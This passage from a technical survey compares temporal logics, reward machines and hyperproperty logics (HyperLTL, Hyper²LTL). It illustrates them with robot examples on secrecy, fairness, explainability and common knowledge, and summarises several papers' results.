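A smaller extension adds only operators for counting steps in cycles. *Temporal logic with operators for counting modulo n* (1987) introduces several, including a version of "always" that applies only to every m-th step. With m = 2, applying that operator to Insp gives the whole formula. But knowing the number of the current step does not help with counting events. Suppose a single button switches the robot between manual and automatic mode, and the motor must be off whenever the number of presses so far is odd. An automaton with two states can check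 this. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* states that first-order logic with predicates for counting steps in cycles can express exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Telling whether a count of events is odd or even is well known to be outside AC⁰.

An engineer can also keep LTL and enlarge the robot's state. If a variable Manual flips at each press of the button, then G (Manual → ¬Motor) is enough, and LTL can also express the rule for flipping the variable. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* uses the same idea with numbers. It allows integer arithmetic inside the formulas, which can then express the even-step requirement if one ignores the values of the integer variables. Enlarging the state works for every regular requirement, because an automaton's current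 state can always be added to the system's state. This approach may be the best choice in practice, since *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* attributes LTL's popularity to the comparatively low complexity of its decision procedures. The added variable replaces the set quantifier, as the symbol Reach did when it made reachability first-order.

### Reward machines

An engineer may want to train the robot to follow a pattern instead of checking a finished design. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. Most algorithms assume that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that at each step it depends only on the latest transition. A Markovian reward cannot differ between a missed inspection at an even step and one at an odd step unless the environment's state records whether the step is even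 or odd.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced *reward machines* in 2018 to supply the missing memory. In the definition that Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, use, a reward machine is a tuple

⟨U, u₀, F, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is the set of terminal states. AP is a set of propositions about events, such as Insp. At each step the machine reads which of these propositions are true. The function δᵤ : U × 2^AP → U gives the next machine state, and δᵣ : U × 2^AP → ℝ gives the reward. A separate *labelling function* determines which propositions are true in each state of the environment.

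For the inspections, let U contain the states "even", "odd" and "failed". The machine starts in "even", and only "failed" is terminal. In "even", an inspection gives a reward of 1 and leads to "odd", while a missed inspection gives a reward of -10 and leads to "failed". In "odd", every step gives a reward of 0 and leads back to "even". Suppose people inspect the robot at steps 0, 2 and 3, but not at steps 1 and 4.

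| Step | Inspection | Machine state before | Reward | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | even | 1 | odd |
| 1 | no | odd | 0 | even |
| 2 | yes | even | 1 | odd |
| 3 | yes | odd | 0 | even |
| 4 | no | even | −10 | failed |

Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, this run is worth 1 + 0.81 − 6.561 = −4.751. If there were also an inspection at step 4, the first five steps would be worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 = 2.4661.

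The labelling function assigns the same label to the missed inspections at steps 1 and 4, but their rewards are 0 and −10. If the policy receives the machine's state as input along with the environment's, the reward is Markovian again and ordinary learning algorithms apply. The labelling function still has to detect inspections. Programmers usually write this function by hand, but Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples instead.

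The conditions on a reward machine's transitions are propositional, since each concerns a single step. The machine counts using its states. For any reward r, the finite runs on which the machine has just output r form a regular set, and for any regular set one can build a machine that outputs 1 exactly when the run so far belongs to the set. By the theorem of Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot, reward machines can therefore reward any pattern over finite runs that monadic second-order logic can define. Specifying a reward machine's states and transitions is in effect writing existential quantifiers over sets of steps.

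### Quantifying over objects

Propositional conditions become unwieldy when a task involves many objects. Suppose the robot has to visit every ward in a hospital, in any order, and then return to its dock. A reward machine with one proposition per ward must track which wards the robot has visited, so n wards can require 2ⁿ states.

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) lets the conditions contain quantifiers over objects, so a single transition with the condition ∀X Ward(X) replaces all those states. Because nobody can be in every ward at once, the paper adjusts the meaning of "for all". The machine keeps a buffer of everything it has observed since it entered its current state, and ∀X Ward(X) is true once the buffer contains every ward. The truth of a "there is" condition depends only on the latest observation.

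They tested these *first-order reward machines* in a grid world with coloured, numbered checkpoints. Their system had to learn the machine from the agent's experience, as well as a policy for each machine state. They compared it with a method that learns propositional reward machines, a hand-written first-order machine, and two standard learning algorithms without a machine, one of which had a recurrent network as memory.

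The first task was to visit both yellow checkpoints and then a goal. The algorithm without memory failed, and the recurrent one did well but did not find the best policy. The first-order and propositional methods both learned a correct reward machine and an optimal policy, but the first-order method was considerably faster because its machine had fewer states. In the second task, the agent had to visit any green checkpoint except number 12 and then the goal, while avoiding lava. The two methods performed about equally because their machines had the same number of states. The third task was to visit any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and the goal, in that order. The first-order method succeeded, but the propositional one ran out of time looking for a machine with two more states and twice as many transitions. Ardon and colleagues also reused the machine and policies from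 the first task in grids with four and six yellow checkpoints, and the agent learned much faster than from scratch.

In a building with a fixed list of wards, the quantifiers add no expressive power, because the buffer can hold only finitely many sets of wards and an ordinary reward machine with more states could track them. With quantifiers, though, one short condition covers buildings with any number of wards. In the second task, the quantifiers saved no states and the first-order method gained nothing, which supports this reading.

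### Nested events

Finite automata cannot recognize some patterns. Suppose a manager grants the robot access to a floor, then to a room on that floor, then to a cabinet in that room. The building's rule is that the manager must revoke every grant, the most recent first, so that access to the cabinet never outlasts access to the room. If the grants can nest to any depth, a machine with n states cannot enforce this rule. Consider the n + 1 runs that begin with 0, 1, 2, …, n grants. Since the machine has only n states, it must be in the same state after i grants as after j grants, for some i < j. After i correct revocations, the first run is complete and the second still has open grants, but the machine cannot distinguish them.

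Monadic second-order logic over the order of the steps can't express this property either, since it expresses only what finite automata can check. Full second-order logic can express it by quantifying over a relation. The formula is true when some relation M pairs each grant with a later revocation of the same permission, leaves no revocation unpaired, and never lets two pairs cross. If the building has at most five levels of access, a finite automaton is again enough.

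*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward machine a *stack*, a list that it can change only at the top. At each step the machine reads its state, the current event and the top symbol, then moves to a new state and replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty. For the building's rule, each grant puts a symbol on the stack, and a revocation removes it if the top symbol is for the same permission. These machines can reward any *deterministic context-free* pattern, which includes all regular patterns and many kinds of nesting.

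The number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and a policy that uses the whole stack has to handle all of them. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top k symbols. In their main example, an agent finds treasure in a maze and must return by retracing its path. The top symbol is enough for this task because it records the move the agent has to undo next.

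The counting reward automata of Bester and colleagues (2024), an earlier extension, use counters instead. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so these automata are more expressive than machines with a single stack. But they can store a path only by encoding it as a number, and Varricchione and colleagues show that for some nested tasks the number of counter values must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

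They ran experiments in five domains:

- In a task from Bester and colleagues, the agent had to observe C as many times as it had observed A. The agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task, as did one of two agents with counters. The agent that saw the whole stack and the other counting agent improved late and did not catch up.
- In the treasure maze, the top-of-stack agent succeeded on grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20. The whole-stack agent and one counting agent succeeded only on the smallest, and the other counting agent on none.
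- With several treasures and a safe place to bring them to, the top-of-stack agent succeeded on both grids and the whole-stack agent on neither.
- In a delivery task on a 20×20 grid, some agents trained on episodes of four deliveries and then had to make eight. Only those with a hierarchical learning method, which trains separate policies for subtasks, came to do so consistently.
- In a continuous world, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then touch two others in an order that depended on the first eight. On the larger map, only the agent with the pushdown machine learned the task, and a recurrent network without the machine did not.

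The treasure maze results are partly due to the counters, which took exponentially many operations to update, because the experimenters ended each episode after a fixed amount of real time. Every episode also had a maximum length, so an ordinary reward machine with enough states could in principle have represented each of these tasks. The experiments are therefore evidence that a stack is a compact memory that makes learning easier. The proof that no finite machine suffices concerns unlimited nesting.

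### LTL and reward machines compared

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markovian rewards, LTL and reward machines. It defines an objective as a ranking of policies, with ties allowed. An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that a run satisfies it, and a reward machine ranks them by expected discounted reward. Formalism A is at least as expressive as B if, in every finite environment, A can produce every ranking that B can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms.

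Both can express a ranking that Markovian rewards cannot. Suppose the robot shuttles between two floors, starting on either with equal probability, and on each floor it can announce itself with a bell or a light. Its owner wants different signals on the two floors but does not care which goes where. Preferring "bell, light" to "bell, bell" means that the light must earn more than the bell on the second floor. Preferring "light, bell" to "light, light" means the opposite, so no Markovian reward works. A reward machine can remember the previous signal, and LTL can use the formula

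G ((Bell → X Light) ∧ (Light → X Bell))

LTL can also produce a ranking that reward machines cannot. Suppose that at each step the robot either stays in the hall or, with probability α, rolls onto the stairs and remains there. Under G ¬Stairs, the policy with α = 0 scores 1 and every policy with α > 0 scores 0, because with any positive α the robot eventually reaches the stairs with probability 1. A reward machine cannot rank the first policy above the others while ranking the others equal. A tiny α makes almost no difference for a long time, and discounting gives little weight to what happens later, so the score changes continuously with α. If all the policies with α > 0 have the same score, the policy with α = 0 must have it too.

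For example, suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at which it is in the hall, with γ = 0.9. The expected discounted return is 10 for the policy with α = 0 and about 9.91 for the policy with α = 0.001, although under the second policy the robot will almost certainly end up on the stairs.

LTL's ranking is not obviously the better one here. Most owners would prefer a robot that takes about a thousand steps to reach the stairs over one that takes two, but G ¬Stairs ranks them equal. However, the continuity of reward machines also means they cannot give absolute priority to staying off the stairs. If taking some risk lets the robot gain a fixed amount of extra reward by other means, a small enough risk is always worth taking.

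Reward machines have an advantage over LTL when there are more than two grades of success. Suppose the robot has three policies, which are to always deliver quickly, always deliver slowly or never deliver, and each policy produces exactly one run. A reward machine can give these policies rewards of 1, 0 and −1 per step, respectively. An LTL formula is either true or false on each run, so at least two of the policies must tie.

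Other papers nevertheless rank one formalism above the other. Li and colleagues say that reward machines cover regular expressions and LTL over finite runs. Shao ranks LTL above reward machines because reward machines cannot express properties of infinite sequences. Much of this disagreement disappears once one specifies what the formalism is needed for.

Li and colleagues are right about finite runs, where reward machines recognise all regular sets and LTL recognises only the star-free ones. The even-step requirement is regular but not star-free. Shao is right that LTL can express some properties of infinite runs that reward machines cannot. One example is "the robot visits its dock infinitely often" (GF Dock), because no finite part of a run settles whether it is true. But it does not follow that reward machines are strictly weaker than LTL, as Shao also claims. A reward machine detects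 a missed inspection at an even step as soon as it happens, and no LTL formula expresses the even-step requirement on infinite runs either. Büchi's automata for infinite runs can express both examples.

Subramani and colleagues study a third task, ranking policies, where the differences come from discounting and the number of grades rather than from counting. Shao cites a 2024 result by Le and colleagues that one can translate LTL objectives into reward machines if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Subramani and colleagues consider only *stationary* policies, which choose actions based only on the environment's current state. This restriction matters for reward machines, which are meant to reward behaviour that depends on the past. Subramani and colleagues' proofs that a formalism cannot express some ranking also hold for policies with memory, but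 some of their positive results do not.

LTL and discounted reward machines also share a limit. Both score each run and rank policies by their average score. Subramani and colleagues prove that no objective of this form can express "deliver with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for doing better", because any scoring that rewards delivery also rewards delivering more often. They note that, at least where only finitely many runs are possible, a target like this must violate one of the standard axioms of rational choice, and they leave open whether such targets are reasonable. People do set reliability targets like this, though, and whether a robot meets one depends on all its possible runs taken together.

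## Requirements that compare several runs

A reliability target depends on all of a robot's runs, but a requirement that compares only two runs can also fail to be a trace property. Suppose the robot carries a parcel to a private address in either the east wing or the west wing. Visitors in the lobby see only a light on the robot's lid, which is green or red. The owner requires that visitors learn nothing about the address from the light.

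Consider two runs, each of which repeats a single state forever:

r₁: (east, green), (east, green), (east, green), …

r₂: (west, red), (west, red), (west, red), …

Suppose there were a trace property P that a robot has exactly when it keeps the secret. A robot whose light is always green keeps it, and r₁ can be one of that robot's runs, so r₁ belongs to P. A robot whose light is always red also keeps it, so r₂ belongs to P by the same reasoning. Consider a robot whose only runs are r₁ and r₂. Both runs belong to P, so the robot has P, yet every visitor can tell from the light where the parcel is going. So there is no such P. A more expressive logic for describing single runs would not help, because the proof applies to any set of runs P.

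### Hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of runs. A system has the hyperproperty if the set of all its runs is one of the members. A trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty whose members are the subsets of P. Secrecy has {r₁} and {r₂} as members but not {r₁, r₂}, so it does not correspond to any trace property.

Some requirements that compare several runs concern performance rather than secrecy. For example, a service contract may require that the mean response time over all executions be at most one second. A very slow run is acceptable if such runs are rare enough, so nobody can judge one run without knowing the others.

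Clarkson and Schneider's own examples need only second-order logic, even though a run is a function from steps to states and a hyperproperty is two levels above that. They believe that second-order logic is enough for every hyperproperty, because higher-order logic reduces to it. This cannot mean that each hyperproperty has its own sentence, since there are more hyperproperties than sentences. The same is true of trace properties. They leave open whether the hyperproperties people care about need the full power of second-order logic. This question matters more in practice because, as they note, some fragments of second-order logic have complete proof systems, although the full logic has none.

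### HyperLTL

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, proposed a much smaller language. HyperLTL puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula:

φ ::= ∀π φ | ∃π φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

The variable π stands for a run of the system, and a_π means that the proposition a is true on that run at the current step. The temporal operators move all the chosen runs forward together, one step at a time.

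Suppose visitors can also see whether the stop command is in force, and the light may react to that. Secrecy is then

∀π ∀π′ (G (Stop_π ↔ Stop_π′) → G (Green_π ↔ Green_π′))

In words, any two runs with the same stop commands show the same lights. The address does not appear in the formula because it may differ between the runs. Security researchers call this requirement *observational determinism*. When a system violates it, a model checker returns two runs as the counterexample. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* that an engineer may still struggle to see what went wrong, because the cause can be a secret input that is not in the formula. They built a tool that searches the two runs for the inputs that caused the difference.

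The robustness of a neural network takes the same form. Suppose the robot's camera produces a black-and-white image, and a network scores from 0 to 9 how likely it is that a person is in the way. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, express robustness by requiring that a network f give similar outputs on every pair of inputs that are close together. For a HyperLTL version, let each run show an image at step 0 and its score at step 1:

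∀π ∀π′ (Near(π, π′) → X Similar(π, π′))

Here Near means "at most one pixel differs" and Similar means "the scores differ by at most 1". Both are propositional formulas about a pair of runs. If Similar required equal scores, the network would have to give every image the same score, because changing one pixel at a time can turn any image into any other.

Seshia and colleagues classify robustness around one fixed input as a trace property. If the input is an image and an engineer knows the right answer for it, each run on a nearby image can be checked separately for that answer. When nobody has specified the right answers, engineers can require consistency by comparing runs.

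*Individual fairness* requires that similar people get similar treatment. Suppose a program decides which delivery requests the robot handles first, and only the urgency and weight of the parcel should count:

∀π ∀π′ (((Urgent_π ↔ Urgent_π′) ∧ (Heavy_π ↔ Heavy_π′)) → X (First_π ↔ First_π′))

The sender's age or sex may differ between π and π′, but it must not affect the decision, just as the address must not affect the light. Someone still has to choose which attributes count as sensitive. Fairness between groups is harder to express. For example, *demographic parity* requires each decision's probability to be independent of the sensitive attributes. Seshia and colleagues classify it as a probabilistic hyperproperty, and HyperLTL cannot express probabilities.

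### First-order over runs, second-order over steps

Each HyperLTL quantifier picks a single run, so the logic is first-order if the individuals are runs. Finkbeiner and Zimmermann (2016), in *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties*, prove that, as in first-order logic, any HyperLTL sentence satisfied by some set of runs is also satisfied by a countable one. The countable set can be built by starting with any run in the original set and repeatedly adding the runs needed to satisfy the "there is" quantifiers. Over arbitrary sets of runs, HyperLTL therefore cannot require that every infinite sequence of button presses occur on some run, because there are uncountably many such sequences.

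A HyperLTL formula can require infinitely many runs. Suppose a robot rings its bell exactly once on every run, rings it at step 0 on some run, and for every run has another on which the bell rings one step later. HyperLTL can express all three conditions, and only an infinite set of runs satisfies them. By contrast, if an LTL formula can be satisfied at all, it is satisfied by a single run that eventually repeats the same cycle of steps forever.

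If the individuals are steps, HyperLTL is no longer first-order. Choosing a run then means choosing a set of steps for each proposition, much as in QPTL. HyperLTL can sometimes exploit this to count. Suppose the robot has at least one run on which some signal Q is on at step 0 and alternates from then on. Then

∀π ∃π′ (Q_π′ ∧ G (Q_π′ ↔ X ¬Q_π′) ∧ G (Q_π′ → Insp_π))

requires an inspection at every even step of every run, which LTL cannot express. The run π′ plays the part of the quantified set. If the robot has no run on which Q alternates this way, the formula is false however often people inspect the robot, because HyperLTL can choose only among the runs that the system has.

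Finkbeiner and Zimmermann also compare HyperLTL with a first-order logic whose individuals are positions on runs, each consisting of a run and a step. The logic has an order < along each run and a relation E(x, y), which means that x and y are at the same step, possibly on different runs. They prove that this logic, FO[<, E], can express everything HyperLTL can and more. For example, a technician might want one step at which the robot is parked whatever happens:

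∃x ∀y (E(x, y) → Parked(y))

The HyperLTL formula ∀π ∀π′ F (Parked_π ∧ Parked_π′) is too weak because it only requires each pair of runs to be parked at a common step. Suppose a robot has three runs, and it is parked only at steps 1 and 2 on the first, only at 2 and 3 on the second, and only at 1 and 3 on the third. The formula holds, although no step is parked on all three runs. More quantifiers would rule out this example but not larger ones, because the formula would still compare a fixed number of runs, and the technician requires a single step at which the robot is parked on every run. Finkbeiner and Zimmermann also proved a counterpart of Kamp's theorem for hyperproperties by finding a fragment of FO[<, E] that is exactly as expressive as HyperLTL. Formulas in this fragment first choose some runs by their starting positions and then refer only to positions on those runs.

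HyperQPTL extends HyperLTL with quantifiers over propositions, as QPTL extends LTL. It can express counting without using a run from the system to do so. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) cites *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (2020) for the result that HyperQPTL is strictly more expressive than FO[<, E].

### Running the robot beside a copy of itself

Engineers can often avoid these logics altogether. To compare two runs, they can build a single system out of two copies of the robot, with separate variables such as Green₁ and Green₂. Each run of the combined system is a pair of runs of the original, so secrecy becomes an LTL formula:

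G (Stop₁ ↔ Stop₂) → G (Green₁ ↔ Green₂)

This technique is called *self-composition*. An ordinary model checker can check the formula, but a robot with a thousand states gives a combined system with up to a million.

Suppose the light turns red when the battery falls below half, and the west wing is further away than the east wing. Both copies start with full batteries and no stop command, the first with an eastern address and the second with a western one. At some step the second battery is below half and the first is not, so the lights differ and the model checker reports a violation, even though each run looks harmless on its own. If the engineer changes the light to be red exactly when the stop command is in force, the invariant that this holds in each copy proves the formula.

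Lamport and Schneider apply self-composition in TLA. The slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* list two conditions for it to work, both of which TLA already meets for other reasons. First, a state gives a value to every variable, so joining two renamed copies of a specification with "and" describes a pair of runs. Second, repeating a state does not affect whether a formula is true, so one copy can pause while the other moves.

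Self-composition needs a fixed number of copies, so it does not cover a mean over all executions. It also runs into trouble with requirements of the form "for every run there is another". Suppose the light is green or red at random, whatever the address. The secrecy formula is now false, although the light reveals nothing. A better requirement is *generalized noninterference*. As Clarkson and Schneider state it, for any two runs there must be a third with the private inputs of the first and the public events of the second:

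∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G ((East_π″ ↔ East_π) ∧ (Stop_π″ ↔ Stop_π′) ∧ (Green_π″ ↔ Green_π′))

Three copies of the robot are not enough to check this, because an LTL formula about the combined system would have to be true for every choice of third run, while the requirement is only that one suitable run exists. One can try to construct that run step by step as the other two unfold, but this may fail even when a suitable run exists. Suppose the light stays off until step 5. For eastern addresses the robot picks the colour at random at step 5, and for western addresses it picks the colour at random at step 0 and stores it. Visitors cannot tell the difference. But to match an eastern run with a western one, the construction must choose the stored colour at step 0, five steps before the colour in the eastern run is picked.

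An engineer could instead bind the third copy's variables with a "there is" quantifier. But each variable takes a whole sequence of values, so this is again a second-order quantifier over steps. Failures are also harder to demonstrate. Coenen and colleagues explain that refuting "there is a run" takes a proof about the whole system, whereas one run is enough to refute "for every run". The model checker they use therefore returns only the runs for the outer "for every" quantifiers.

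Requirements of this form can also fail after a software update that only removes runs. Such an update preserves every trace property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. For example, the old light might be random and the new one always green for east and red for west. Every new run was possible before, but the new robot reveals the address. Removing runs cannot break the two-run secrecy formula, because it cannot create a pair of runs that disagree. Generalized noninterference also ignores probabilities, so it accepts a light that is green on 99% of eastern trips and 1% of western ones.

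### Training agents on HyperLTL formulas

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL formulas to train agents. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid. The firefighter must put out every fire, and the medic must reach every victim. The two must stay within communication range of each other, and the medic must not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula begins ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, where τ₁ is the firefighter's path and τ₂ is the medic's, so the medic's path can depend on the firefighter's.

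The method first replaces "there is a path τ₂" with a *Skolem function*, which produces τ₂ from τ₁ and which the agents must learn. It then turns the rest of the formula into a numerical score. A condition such as "the distance is less than 3" scores 3 minus the distance. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "always" takes the lowest score along the run, and "eventually" takes the highest. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses the result as its reward. Hsu and colleagues derived the scoring functions from the formulas by hand.

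On a 3×3 grid, agents trained this way took 19 steps on average to put out the fires and 144 to reach the victims, compared with 33 and 787 for agents trained by the same algorithm with a hand-written reward. On a 5×5 grid, both groups took about the same time to put out the fires. The agents trained with the formula needed about 8,060 steps to rescue the victims, and those with the hand-written reward did not rescue them within 10,000.

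In another task, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues tested a standard algorithm alone, with a *shield* that blocks unsafe actions, and with their own method. The averages below are from ten training runs of 1,000 episodes each.

| Map | Algorithm alone | With shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.58 steps, 0.25 collisions |
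| Pentagon | 36.46 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.90 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 11.99 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.50 steps, 0 collisions | 12.48 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.28 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.46 steps, 0 collisions | 23.20 steps, 0 collisions |

HypRL was fastest on three maps. It also had the most collisions on two of those, although the margins of error are wide. The formula forbids collisions, but a reward derived from it only discourages them, whereas a shield prevents them.

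These experiments are weak evidence that the tasks need a logic of hyperproperties. The two paths belong to two agents in the same world, so one can also treat them as a single joint run. All four firefighting requirements are LTL formulas about that run, and HypRL calculates its scores from the two paths joined. The results mainly support the method of turning formulas into rewards.

### Explainability

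If a program rejects a job applicant, one may want the applicant to be able to know why. Finkbeiner and Siber formalise this by adding two operators to LTL, each of which compares runs:

- K_a φ ("a knows φ") is true at a step if φ is true at that step on every run that has looked the same to a so far.
- φ ◇→_a ψ ("if φ had been true, ψ might have been") is true if, among the runs most similar to the actual one on which φ is true, at least one also makes ψ true. The subscript allows different agents to have different standards of similarity.

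One of their requirements, for an applicant a, is

G (¬Offer → ⋁ K_a ((α ∧ β) ◇→_a Offer))

where the large "or" covers all pairs α, β of attributes the applicant might have had. In words, whenever there is no offer, the applicant knows of some particular pair that could have led to one.

In the paper's example, a recruiter looks for a field and a gender, and makes an offer if the applicant matches both. Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the most similar run on which she applies for sales, she gets the offer. If the system shows her the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have succeeded, and the requirement is met. If the system doesn't show her the preferences, she can't tell this run from one on which the recruiter wanted an accountant and applying for sales would have failed. She then knows only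 that some other application would have succeeded. Moving K_a in front of the "or" weakens the requirement so that this knowledge is enough.

The applicant cannot act on the explanation "You would have got the job as a man." One can exclude such explanations by defining similarity so that runs in which her gender differs do not count as similar, which makes the requirement harder to meet.

Finkbeiner and Siber translate every formula of their logic into FO[<, E], so an algorithm can decide whether a finite system meets such a requirement. They report no experiments.

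Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, built a tool for a related logic. When the cause can involve actions at any number of earlier steps, a fixed list of possible explanations is not enough, so they write "there is a cause X such that agent a knows X caused the outcome", where X is a set of runs. Quantifying over sets of runs usually makes automatic checking impossible. But under their definition, an outcome has only one cause at each step of a run, so the algorithm only has to check that the cause is the same on all runs that look alike to the agent, which requires only quantifiers over single runs.

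They tested the tool on an auction in which the price falls until somebody bids. They asked whether a losing bidder always knows which of their own bids would have won, and whether that bidder can ever tell that a particular rival has bid. The second question is about secrecy, which needs runs that look alike but differ in the secret, whereas the first is about explainability, which rules out runs that look alike but differ in the cause.

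When bidders see only their own bids, the auction keeps the secret, but losers cannot explain their losses. When everybody sees all the bids, losers can explain their losses, but the auction reveals the secret. In a third version, the system announces that the first bid has arrived without saying who made it. This version meets both requirements with three, four or five bidders, but with two it reveals the secret, because a bidder who has not bid knows that the other one has. Losers in the third version still cannot explain their losses by what the other bidders did, because they would need to know more about the other bids. Each check took the tool at most about ten seconds.

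## Common knowledge and other requirements about sets of runs

Suppose two robots are carrying a cabinet, which falls if one stops before the other. The owner requires that they stop only after a stop order and always at the same step. The operator sends the order to robot 1 by radio, and robot 1 passes it on to robot 2. Robot 1 cannot safely stop yet, because its message may not have arrived. Robot 2 can send an acknowledgement, but it does not know whether that has arrived, and the sender of every further message has the same problem.

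The robots lack *common knowledge* of the order. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that if generals can only attack together, they must have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack.

Similar reasoning applies to the robots. Suppose both stop at step 10 of some run. Robot 1 can tell when it is standing still, so it also stops at step 10 of every run that has looked the same to it so far, and robot 2 stops with it. By the same argument, both stop at step 10 of every run that has looked to robot 2 like one of those, and so on along any chain of runs in which at least one robot cannot tell each run from the next. The robots stop only after an order, so there has been an order on every run in the chain, and this makes the order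 common knowledge.

According to *Common knowledge revisited*, communication that is not guaranteed cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without any communication. Robots that rely on a radio that may lose messages can therefore meet the owner's requirement only by never stopping. A siren that both robots are certain to hear at the same step would solve the problem, because each robot can tell runs with the siren from runs without it.

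### Why HyperLTL is not enough

As in the explainability requirements, an agent knows a fact if it is true on every run that looks the same to the agent, but here the comparison covers whole runs, not just the steps so far. Let π ~₁ π′ mean that π and π′ agree at every step on everything robot 1 can see, and let Halted mean that robot 1 has stopped. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, point out that HyperLTL can express this kind of knowledge. For example, "robot 1 stops only on runs where it knows of an order" becomes

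∀π ∀π′ ((F Halted_π ∧ π ~₁ π′) → F Order_π′)

A third quantifier adds that robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows:

∀π ∀π′ ∀π″ ((F Halted_π ∧ π ~₁ π′ ∧ π′ ~₂ π″) → F Order_π″)

Each further "knows that" in a chain needs another quantifier. A formula of this kind with ten quantifiers therefore covers chains of nine, but common knowledge requires chains of every length.

A different formula might still express the endless chain. Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann (2023), in *The Complexity of Second-order HyperLTL*, state that quantifiers over single runs cannot express it, and cite Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*. The theorem in the 2014 paper, however, is about a single agent that sees nothing and can only count steps. The requirement is that at some step after the first, the agent knows that p is false. All runs look alike to this agent, so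 p must be false on every run at that step. This is essentially the same requirement as the technician's, who wanted one step at which the robot is parked whatever happens.

For each n, Bozzelli and colleagues construct two finite systems, only one of which meets the requirement. They prove that no formula shorter than n distinguishes them, even in HyperCTL*, a branching-time extension of HyperLTL. In a group of one, common knowledge is that agent's knowledge, so the theorem shows that HyperLTL cannot express common knowledge at a particular step. It does not cover common knowledge judged on whole runs, as in the two formulas above.

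For whole runs, a chain of runs can imitate a computation. In such a chain, each run lists two snapshots of a computer's unlimited memory, one cell per step. Agent 1 sees only the first snapshot and agent 2 only the second. In some runs the second snapshot shows the memory one operation after the first, and in others the two snapshots are equal. A finite system can generate exactly these runs because each cell's next content depends only on nearby cells.

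The chain starts with the run on which both snapshots show the initial memory. Agent 1 cannot distinguish this run from the one that leads from the initial memory to the next one. Agent 2 cannot distinguish that second run from the one on which both snapshots show the next memory, and the chain continues this way through the whole computation. (It can also go backwards, but that never leads to a halt that the program would not reach anyway.) "The program has not halted" is therefore common knowledge exactly when the program never halts. No algorithm can decide this for every program, but algorithms can decide whether a finite system satisfies a HyperLTL formula, so no HyperLTL formula expresses common knowledge on whole runs. The same argument rules out HyperQPTL, although Beutner and colleagues note that its quantifiers over propositions are enough to express one agent's knowledge at a step.

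### A quantifier over sets of runs

Beutner and colleagues introduced Hyper²LTL, which extends HyperLTL with quantifiers over sets of runs. In slightly simplified notation, φ is common knowledge between two agents on the run π if

∃X (π ∈ X ∧ ∀π′ ∈ X ∀π″ ((π′ ~₁ π″ ∨ π′ ~₂ π″) → π″ ∈ X) ∧ ∀π′ ∈ X φ(π′))

The formula requires that X contain π, that X be *closed*, and that φ be true on every run in X. Closed means that if X contains a run, it also contains every run of the system that at least one agent cannot distinguish from it. The first two conditions force X to contain every run that a chain from π can reach, so the third makes φ true on all of them. Conversely, if φ is common knowledge, the set of all runs that such chains reach meets all three conditions. Monadic second-order logic defines reachability the same way, with transitions between states in place of pairs of indistinguishable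 runs.

The logic is second-order if runs are the individuals, and third-order if steps are.

Beutner and colleagues illustrate the formula with a system that shows one signal, a, b, c or d, at each step. Agent 1 sees only a and d, and agent 2 sees only c and d. The actual run consists of n a's followed by d forever. The question is whether it is common knowledge that the second signal is a. For n = 3, the set X grows as follows.

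| Run | Why it belongs to X | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| a a a d d d … | it is the actual run | a |
| a a b d d d … | agent 2 cannot tell it from a a a d d d … | a |
| a a c d d d … | agent 1 cannot tell it from a a b d d d … | a |
| a b c d d d … | agent 2 cannot tell it from a a c d d d … | b |
| a c c d d d … | agent 1 cannot tell it from a b c d d d … | c |

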